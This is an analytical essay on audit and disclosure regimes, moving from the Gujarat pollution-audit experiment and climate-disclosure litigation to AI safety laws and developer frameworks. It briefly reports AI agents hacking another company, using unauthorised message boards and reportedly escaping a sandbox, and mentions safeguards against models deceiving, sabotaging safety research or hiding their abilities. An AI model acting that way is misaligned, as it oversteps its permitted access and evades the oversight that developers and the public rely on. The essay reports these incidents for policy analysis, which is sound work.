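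Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

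Yet factories, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

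| Change | How it worked | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The researchers chose each factory's auditor | Factories couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency no longer won business |
| Fixed pay from a central pool | Auditors earned 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they found | Factories couldn't withhold payment over a bad result, and auditors could afford to take the measurements |
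| Re-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings without warning | Auditors who invented readings risked discovery |
| Pay for accuracy, in 2010 only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000 | Accurate work paid better than careless work |

The researchers also had colleges re-check a sample of the factories that had kept the old system. In 29% of audits there, auditors had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, the rate of false passes was 80% lower, at about 6%.

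Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the difference.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so the average fall was modest. Most of it came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off a factory's electricity, for factories far above the limit, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

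Because this experiment was randomized, it provides stronger evidence than the before-and-after comparisons behind most research on disclosure. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Re-checks do little if a factory can still hire a lenient auditor, for example, and assigning auditors at random does little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Other evidence in the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own.

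The results come from factories in one state, mostly textile factories, where the regulator was willing to punish. Pollution is also easier to re-check than most of what companies disclose. Two laboratories testing the same waste water should get similar figures, but two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company manages its risks well.

### A factory certified weeks before it burned

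Inspections of working conditions have many of the weaknesses of the old Gujarat system. In August 2012 the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, received a certificate under SA8000, a private standard that covers safety, child labour and working hours. About three weeks later a fire there killed more than 250 people. Many couldn't get out because exits were locked and windows had bars.

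RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued the certificate after a local subcontractor inspected the factory, as Declan Walsh and Steven Greenhouse reported in *The New York Times* in December 2012. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire. That makes the inspectors less responsible for the fire, but the standard required safe exits whatever the cause.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when they had audited the same factory before, or when the team had less training.

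The study had no independent re-check, so it couldn't measure how many violations the auditors missed. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might also run better factories. But the pattern is what we would expect from the Gujarat results.

### Does assurance improve sustainability reports?

Assurance seems to make the figures in sustainability reports more accurate, but it does much less about what companies leave out. Brian Ballou and colleagues (2018) found that companies with assurance were more likely to correct their earlier sustainability reports, which suggests that the checks helped them find mistakes. But companies that choose to pay for assurance may also be more careful to begin with.

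*Sustainability Reports as Simulacra?* (Olivier Boiral, 2013) compared 23 reports from energy and mining companies with news coverage and other outside sources. All of the reports were graded A or A+, the top two grades in the Global Reporting Initiative's scheme at the time, and A+ meant that a report had outside assurance. The reports left out about 90% of the significant negative events that Boiral found.

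An assurance provider that checks whether a company's reported accident rate matches its records may have no reason to search the news for a spill the report omits. Similarly, auditors approved nearly all the EU sustainability statements that ESMA examined, although many of the companies hadn't adequately explained why they left topics out.

### The terms OpenAI set for outside investigators

AI developers have mostly decided what outsiders may examine. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

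OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that almost all the evidence came from an even shorter period, 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards in May, before the agreed period.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the agents and asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the design of the test had contributed.

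The terms excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the company had investigated and responded properly. METR had itself recommended a broader inquiry that would establish what safeguards were active, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the report was good but contained little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

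Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. It shared about 1,300 full transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, and it provided computing credits, of which the investigators used about $400,000. They had planned to spend two days at its offices. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and they substantially revised their findings.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

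METR took no fee, so OpenAI couldn't influence it by withholding payment. But METR needs developers to keep inviting it in, which gives them the same power that a Gujarat factory had over its auditor under the old system, because the factory could hire a different one the next year. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from allowing investigations affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

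### Illinois requires an audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from January 2028. The act otherwise largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Illinois's AI safety law requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier model safety (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any deviations and recommends improvements. A developer that fails to get an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation.

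Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of all the developer's duties under the Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) and the law firm Wilson Sonsini say it covers only the duties concerning the framework. If they are right, the auditor won't have to check whether the developer reported its critical safety incidents.

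The auditor will have better access than the OpenAI investigators did. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework. An auditor could therefore discover that a developer had skipped a promised test or appointed a safety officer with no power to delay a release.

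The state may see less than the auditor, because the developer can redact the audit report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to the full version, though the developer must keep a copy. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator received the auditor's report in a fixed format that included the pollution readings.

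By making broken promises easier to detect, the audit also gives developers another reason to keep their promises vague.

Other American legislators have proposed similar checks. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual audit. The trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) objected that its audit rules raised "significant practical and implementation concerns". A bill in the New York State Senate would make developers hire an outside verifier every year. A draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the auditors, but developers would still hire them.

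### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither makes a developer get an audit.

SB 813 lets the state recognise "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The bill gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants must show that they are competent and describe the methods they plan to use. The agency must also write suspension procedures that take account of false statements in an organisation's audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor security.

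A developer may pay one of these organisations at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An auditor could still be lenient in the hope that the developer will hire it again.

SB 813's author, state senator Jerry McNerney, called it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a statement. Careful companies are therefore the most likely to volunteer. An audit could help a developer in court, because the law makes it relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

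Earlier versions would have rewarded developers much more. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a draft under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have been close to a safe harbour and would have given developers a strong reason to seek the most lenient certifier.

The second law, AB 1405, deals with auditors who check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. From January 2029, they must join a public register before doing such work. The law bars them from auditing systems they helped to build and from staffing an audit with anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

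Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law bans it only while the audit is under way. An auditor who hopes to work for a leading AI developer can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends.

AB 1405 also requires auditors to report anything within the scope of the audit that they didn't assess, and any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. This would make the limits of an audit clear to anyone who read the report. But the auditor has to give the report only to the company, which doesn't have to publish it.

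### The EU Code asks whether safeguards work

The EU's Code of Practice puts more weight on testing models than on auditing paperwork. Companies that sign it must normally have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, as well as testing it themselves. They must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and can't store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and results without permission. Otherwise a company could train its model to pass those tests.

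The Code lets a company skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been fully assessed, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception may matter in practice because few organisations have both the expertise and the security to test the most advanced models. The company first decides whether an exception applies, but the AI Office can question its decision.

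### How the new rules compare with Gujarat

None of these rules takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a check compulsory? | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | No | Yes for signatories, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the auditor? | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Central pool | Developer | Developer; pay can't depend on the result | No central pool |
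| Who decides if the auditor is qualified? | State regulator | Law sets requirements; no known state accreditation | State agency under SB 813; AB 1405 only registers auditors | Developer, using the Code's criteria |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, 20% of readings | No known requirement | No requirement | No requirement |
| Who must receive the findings? | Factory and regulator | Developer; redacted copy to the state and public | Developer | Developer; available reports go to the AI Office |

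The American laws rely mainly on qualifications, independence rules and the threat of removal. Gujarat's old system had versions of all three, and 29% of audits under it contained a false pass. AI auditors may behave better, since they will do fewer and more prominent audits and have reputations to protect. A suspiciously clean audit of an AI developer may also attract more attention than one of a textile factory. But well-known accounting firms have approved false accounts, so reputation is not a complete safeguard.

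Copying the Gujarat design exactly would be difficult. It had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories, so researchers could assign auditors at random. There are only a handful of large developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would often pair the same ones again. Developers would also object to a randomly chosen outsider handling their most valuable secrets.

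Central payment and re-checks would be easier to adopt. Illinois can already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, so legislators could fund audits in a similar way. A second evaluator could repeat some of the first one's tests on the same version of a model, and the state could compare the results. Without a check like this, California's agency could suspend an auditor for a false report but would have little chance of discovering that it was false.

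Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". The only AI audit requirement in current American law starts in 2028, so legislators have time to change who hires the auditors before the first mandatory reports appear.

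## How easily are disclosure mandates weakened or repealed?

Illinois's audit requirement can work only if it is still law when it starts in 2028. Many disclosure duties have not lasted that long in their original form because judges, regulators or legislators cut them back, sometimes before any company had filed a report.

### When a label counts as compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and also its power to force people and companies to speak. Every disclosure law forces companies to speak, so much depends on which of three tests a court applies:

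- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for compelled speech. The government needs a compelling interest and must use narrowly tailored means. Few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, which is roughly speech tied to a business transaction. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going much further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. It covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. The duty only has to be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not too burdensome.

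A calorie count on a menu passes easily. A duty to publish an opinion on a political dispute probably fails.

The National Association of Manufacturers used this distinction against the conflict minerals rule. In April 2014, about seven weeks before the first filings were due, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the SEC could not require companies to say their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The majority thought the phrase implied that a company was morally responsible for a war, and compared the requirement to making a company "confess blood on its hands". The rest of the rule survived, so companies still had to investigate their metals and file reports.

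Later that year, in a case about meat labels, the full court held that the *Zauderer* test could apply even to disclosures not meant to prevent deception. The panel reconsidered its conflict minerals ruling and in August 2015 reached the same result by two votes to one. The majority confined *Zauderer* to advertising and labels at the point of sale. It also found no proof that the disclosure would reduce violence in Congo.

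Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, arguing that the statute defined "not conflict free" and that companies could explain the phrase in their own words. The disagreement is hard to settle because whether a company has traced its tin is a factual question, but the phrase also suggests that the company did something wrong.

### California's climate laws

Governor Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 covers companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion. They must report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy (Scopes 1 and 2) from 2026, and emissions from suppliers and customers (Scope 3) from 2027. SB 261 requires companies with revenue above $500 million to report their climate-related financial risks every two years. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026)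 cites the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued over the state's climate disclosure laws. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that opponents complained of massive costs and compelled speech. The Chamber's *Reply ISO Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025) argued that California had not tried to show that its laws could pass strict scrutiny, and had relied entirely on calling the reports commercial speech. The brief repeatedly cited *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against another California law, which made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation.

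In August 2025, a trial judge refused to block either climate law, but the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 that November while it considered the appeal. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel treated the three reporting duties differently.

| Duty | How the court classified it | Test | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial: facts about a company's own operations | Intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
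| Scope 3 emissions | Noncommercial: the conduct of other companies and people | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Climate risk reports | Noncommercial: forecasts and value judgements | Strict scrutiny | No |

The court compared Scope 1 and 2 figures to product warnings for investors, since high emissions may signal lower returns, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). A company that reports its emissions doesn't have to accept blame or endorse California's climate policy. The requirement survived partly because the court also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut these emissions by about 7% to 8%. Downar and colleagues found similar reductions in Britain, as did Tomar in the United States.

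California had no such evidence for Scope 3. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that companies would have had to collect data from suppliers and customers or rely on estimates such as industry averages. The judges did not think either method was accurate enough to justify the mandate when the state could instead encourage voluntary reports or publish its own estimates. They also thought that a company's Scope 3 emissions were too remotely connected to its financial risk.

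SB 261 failed in court because companies would have had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their strategy. The court called this a "speculative and contested policy question". It suggested that California could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. Emissions limits don't require companies to say anything, so they can be easier to defend under the First Amendment than disclosure mandates, which legislators often choose because they seem milder.

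The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to decide the whole case. It must also decide whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without the Scope 3 duty. If not, California could also lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports, the first of which were due the day after the ruling. WilmerHale expected a request for a rehearing, due around 23 November, and thought Supreme Court review was possible.

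American courts have upheld some new reporting duties. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report on their price increases. Like Scope 1 emissions, a price increase is a fact about the company's own business.

### The American climate rule

The SEC approved a climate disclosure rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. Most listed companies would have had to describe how their boards oversaw climate risks and which risks had a material effect on the business. Larger companies would also have had to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions if these were material, and eventually have an outside party check them.

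No company ever had to comply with the SEC's climate disclosure rule. Opponents sued because they thought the SEC had exceeded its powers, while environmental groups sued because they thought the rule was too weak. Nine petitions ended up before the Eighth Circuit appeals court, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *SEC Climate Rescission* (2026). On 4 April 2024, less than a month after approving the rule, the SEC suspended it until the litigation ended.

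After Donald Trump returned to office, the SEC voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending its climate disclosure rule in court. In July it asked the court to decide the case anyway. A ruling that the SEC lacked the power to make the rule would have been harder for a later commission to reverse than a withdrawal. In September the Eighth Circuit declined to rule and put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

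The SEC proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rule in May 2026 and took comments until 3 August. It had not made the rescission final by early December, so the rule is suspended but not repealed. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that the rule never entered the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal rules.

The SEC argues in *Rescission of Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) that Congress never authorised it to require such detailed climate reports from almost every listed company, and that the costs are too high for information that only some investors want. Supporters of the rule could challenge a final rescission in court as arbitrary, according to DLA Piper (2026), although the rescission could also end the existing case.

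Regulators can also weaken a duty without changing any rule. In 2017, SEC staff announced that they would not insist on conflict minerals due diligence. Germany's BAFA stopped reviewing supply chain reports before parliament had voted. Such decisions are quick to make and equally quick for a later government to reverse.

### Cuts by legislators

The EU made the largest cut through ordinary legislation. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed the first "Omnibus", a package of amendments to several sustainability laws. Within about seven weeks, the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started. Negotiators agreed on permanent cuts in December 2025, and the EU adopted them in February 2026.

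| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report on sustainability | Companies that met two of three tests (over 250 employees, €50 million turnover, €25 million in assets), plus smaller listed companies | Companies with over 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million |
| Number of companies | About 50,000 | Fewer than 10,000 |
| Assurance | Limited, with a possible later move to reasonable | Limited only |
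| Standards for particular industries | Planned | Dropped |
| Who must carry out due diligence | Companies with over 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million | Companies with over 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion |

The figure of fewer than 10,000 companies is an inference. The Commission expected its original proposal to exempt about 80% of companies, leaving about 10,000, and legislators then set a much higher turnover threshold.

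H.R. 7085, a bill in the U.S. House, would repeal the conflict minerals duty. Published accounts disagree about whether the House has passed it. Even if it has, the Senate must also pass the bill and the president must sign it before the duty is repealed. The House voted to repeal the same duty in June 2017 as part of a larger financial bill, which then died in the Senate. H.R. 7085 will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

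A neighbouring section of the Dodd-Frank Act shows how long these disputes can last. Section 1504 requires oil, gas and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. A court threw out the SEC's first rule in 2013. Congress cancelled the second in February 2017, using a procedure that lets a simple majority in each house strike down a recent regulation. But Congress left section 1504 itself in place, so the SEC still had to write a rule. It issued a weaker one in December 2020, and the first reports were due in 2024, 14 years after the Act became law.

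### Did weak results invite repeal?

Supporters of cutting disclosure rules usually cite cost first. State financial officers who backed the SEC's proposal to rescind its climate disclosure rule welcomed an estimated saving of more than $7.9 billion for companies (West Kentucky Star, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*). But that saving is not a net gain if shareholders lose information they would have used. Public pension managers told the SEC that climate disclosures provide valuable information that isn't always available elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*).

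The SEC expects companies to keep giving investors the information they want even without a rule. Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) confirms that many companies still report voluntarily. But the British record suggests that the quality of reporting would suffer, since the FCA found that climate reports were clearly better in the first compulsory year than in the last voluntary one.

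In Europe, the main argument for weakening disclosure rules was competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called sustainability reporting a major burden on companies in his 2024 report on the EU economy. This argument gets stronger each time another country cuts its rules. British companies could use it against mandatory climate reporting in 2026, and American companies can now cite Britain as an example.

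Several cuts came before there was evidence that the law had failed, which suggests that poor results were not the main cause of repeal. The appeals court struck down the conflict minerals label before any company had filed. The SEC suspended its climate rule before it took effect, and the European Commission proposed the Omnibus when the first statements under the new EU standards were only starting to appear. The EU's older reporting rules had produced vague reports for years, and legislators responded in 2022 by making the rules stricter.

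The modern slavery laws also count against the idea that failure leads to repeal. Reviewers found little evidence that they worked, yet Britain and Australia are both moving towards tougher laws. The conflict minerals rule fits the idea better, since Congress took up H.R. 7085 after a decade of discouraging GAO reports. But the industry had fought the rule from the start, and Republicans had tried to repeal it long before that decade ended.

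Poor results therefore seem to give both supporters and opponents of a mandate an argument, and which side wins depends on who holds power. Evidence matters more in court, where the government has to justify requiring disclosure. California kept its Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirement partly because researchers had measured a benefit.

### Could Congress override the state AI laws?

Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by passing a federal statute that overrides them, a threat the EU's laws do not face. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

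In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told other agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with laws the administration found too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

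States kept legislating after the order. New York completed its amended RAISE Act in March 2026, Illinois passed its audit requirement in July, and Newsom was still deciding on more AI bills in late September. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance".

Congress had not passed a general pre-emption law by early December 2026, though it could still try before the session ends in January. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, so a bill that simply cancels state safety laws looks unlikely in the next Congress. A bargain that sets a federal standard in exchange for overriding state laws is more plausible. Developers would then still have a disclosure duty, but it could be stronger or weaker than California's, depending on what Trump was willing to sign.

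### Could SB 53 count as compelled speech?

xAI has already used the First Amendment to challenge a California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires companies to publish information about the data they use to train generative AI. The federal trial court declined to block the law. California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, arguing that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

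The climate ruling suggests which parts of SB 53 would be most likely to survive a similar challenge. Critical safety incidents, release dates and the results of a developer's own tests are facts about its operations, much like Scope 1 emissions. A summary of catastrophic risk looks more like the disclosures SB 261 requires, because the company must make predictions about a subject on which people strongly disagree. A challenger could argue that California is forcing developers to treat their products as possible causes of mass death.

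California would have good arguments in defense of SB 53. The law requires developers to describe their procedures, which they can do accurately while saying that they consider a catastrophe very unlikely. They write about their own models rather than about thousands of suppliers, and the leading companies were publishing frameworks before the law existed. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reporting to companies with public shareholders, which would help the state defend duties on privately held developers.

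The state's weak point would be evidence, because even under intermediate scrutiny it would have to show that the reports directly advance its interest in safety, and no study of AI frameworks yet compares with the emissions research. California might argue instead that the reports stop companies from misleading the public about safety. A similar argument failed in the climate case because the state had not shown that companies' statements about climate change routinely misled people.

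A rule requiring developers to run certain tests or secure their model weights would be less exposed to this kind of challenge, because it would regulate conduct. It would also be harder to pass, as the stricter early versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act showed.

### Changes to the EU's AI rules

The EU's AI Act can't be challenged under the First Amendment, but European legislators can postpone a duty quickly, as the sustainability Omnibus showed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until as late as August 2028. The Commission did not propose the same delay for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whose duties already applied.

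The Code of Practice may be easier to weaken than the Act. The AI Office can support a looser version when it updates the Code, or accept less thorough frameworks from signatories, without a vote in the European Parliament.

If the legal duties disappeared, most leading developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, as they did before 2025. The larger loss would be the power to enforce those frameworks. California, for example, could no longer seek penalties from large developers that break their own commitments.

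## What has the first year of compulsory AI frameworks shown?

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had apparently never asked a court to penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. The state sued OpenAI in November after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems, but it cited older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The EU's AI Office, which gained its enforcement powers in August, had questioned more than 30 developers and fined none.

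The first year of compulsory AI frameworks has produced much less evidence than five years of British modern slavery statements or ten years of conflict minerals filings. The evidence consists of a few documents, one alleged broken promise and a series of incidents in which developers lost control of their models. These cases can show how the law works in practice, but not how common any result is.

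### Who published a framework?

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, and in February 2026 a spokesperson said the company was confident it complied with the law. When OpenAI released a new coding model that month, it also published a safety report of the kind SB 53 requires. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published frameworks before 2026, but an older framework doesn't prove that a company now covers all ten required subjects.

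There is no official filing rate, because SB 53 requires companies to publish their frameworks on their own websites and doesn't set up a public register. On 10 August, seven months after the law took effect, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. She chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, which had analysed the bill. The remark was about compliance in general, which includes keeping the promises in a framework as well as publishing one.

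Most of the best-known developers have probably filed frameworks, because they were already publishing them voluntarily. Their filings would therefore be weak evidence of the law's effect. Companies that had published nothing before 2026 would be a better test, but some of them may be too small to count as large frontier developers.

### Anthropic's legal and voluntary documents

Anthropic now has two documents about catastrophic risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains what the company calls its voluntary safety policy. It uses the other, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other legal requirements.

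Anthropic's compulsory framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control over them. It sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area, and explains how the company limits the risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic says much of this grew out of practices it had followed for years. The company reserves its voluntary policy for what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

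The split matters because SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish under the law. Suppose a company lists six safety tests in its legal framework, and those six plus four more in its voluntary policy. The state can seek a penalty if the company skips one of the six, but probably not if it skips one of the other four, unless the company also made a misleading statement about what it had done.

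Having a separate voluntary policy lets a company keep ambitious commitments that it would have good reason to cut if everything had to go into an enforceable document. But readers may assume that both documents bind the company equally. Anthropic argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew, but the law can do that only for commitments that a company puts in the legal document.

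OpenAI doesn't seem to have relied on a similar split between legal and voluntary texts. When a watchdog accused it of breaking its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI disputed what the document meant, but apparently not whether it was binding. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI keep separate texts.

### Weaker promises to pause

The most demanding promise a developer can make is to stop building a model that has become too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, assesses nine leading developers twice a year in its AI Safety Index. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the edition current in July 2026 found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. The companies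 had meanwhile suggested in public that they were open to pausing.

This finding groups companies that dropped a promise with companies that only qualified one, so it doesn't show how far each company moved. It also can't show that SB 53 caused the changes. The law penalises broken promises, which gives companies a reason to promise less, but xAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened their wording in 2025, before the law applied. Competition is at least as likely a cause.

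In its proposals for a federal law, Anthropic made a general argument for flexibility, opposing locking in technical approaches "that may not make sense over time". That is a good reason to let companies replace an outdated test, but a weaker one for letting them drop a promise to stop. The risk of losing ground to less careful rivals is a better argument for dropping that promise.

An agreement among the leading developers could reduce that risk. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that on 4 September 2026, the legislators who wrote the first three compulsory regimes, in California, New York and Illinois, asked these companies to negotiate a safety pact. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech proposed that developers agree jointly on the pace of development and that outsiders verify that they kept to it. This was a call to slow down, though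 Wiener has stopped short of asking for a pause, according to Mission Local. The pact would be another voluntary measure, which the three wanted alongside legislation because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

SB 53 should at least make it easier to see when large developers weaken some of their commitments, because they must publish and justify material changes to the frameworks the law requires. However, a company that puts its promise to pause in a separate voluntary policy could probably drop that promise without giving a reason.

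### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

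The missing safeguards were meant to guard against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy (working independently for extended periods). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in the safety report published with the model.

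| Type of model | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy | OpenAI must add the safeguards | OpenAI must add the safeguards |
| High cybersecurity ability only | OpenAI must add the safeguards | OpenAI need not add them |

OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex in the second row based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Even a judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would therefore have to decide whether the company's tests were good enough.

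Nathan Calvin of Encode AI thought the original wording was clear, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor changed it before the release. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework and explain why afterwards, but the company must comply with the version in force when it releases a model. OpenAI therefore did nothing wrong if its safety report only explained what the framework had always meant, but any change the report made to the rule arguably came too late.

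The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty had become public by early December. Officials may have found no violation or judged the case too hard to win, or they may still be working on it.

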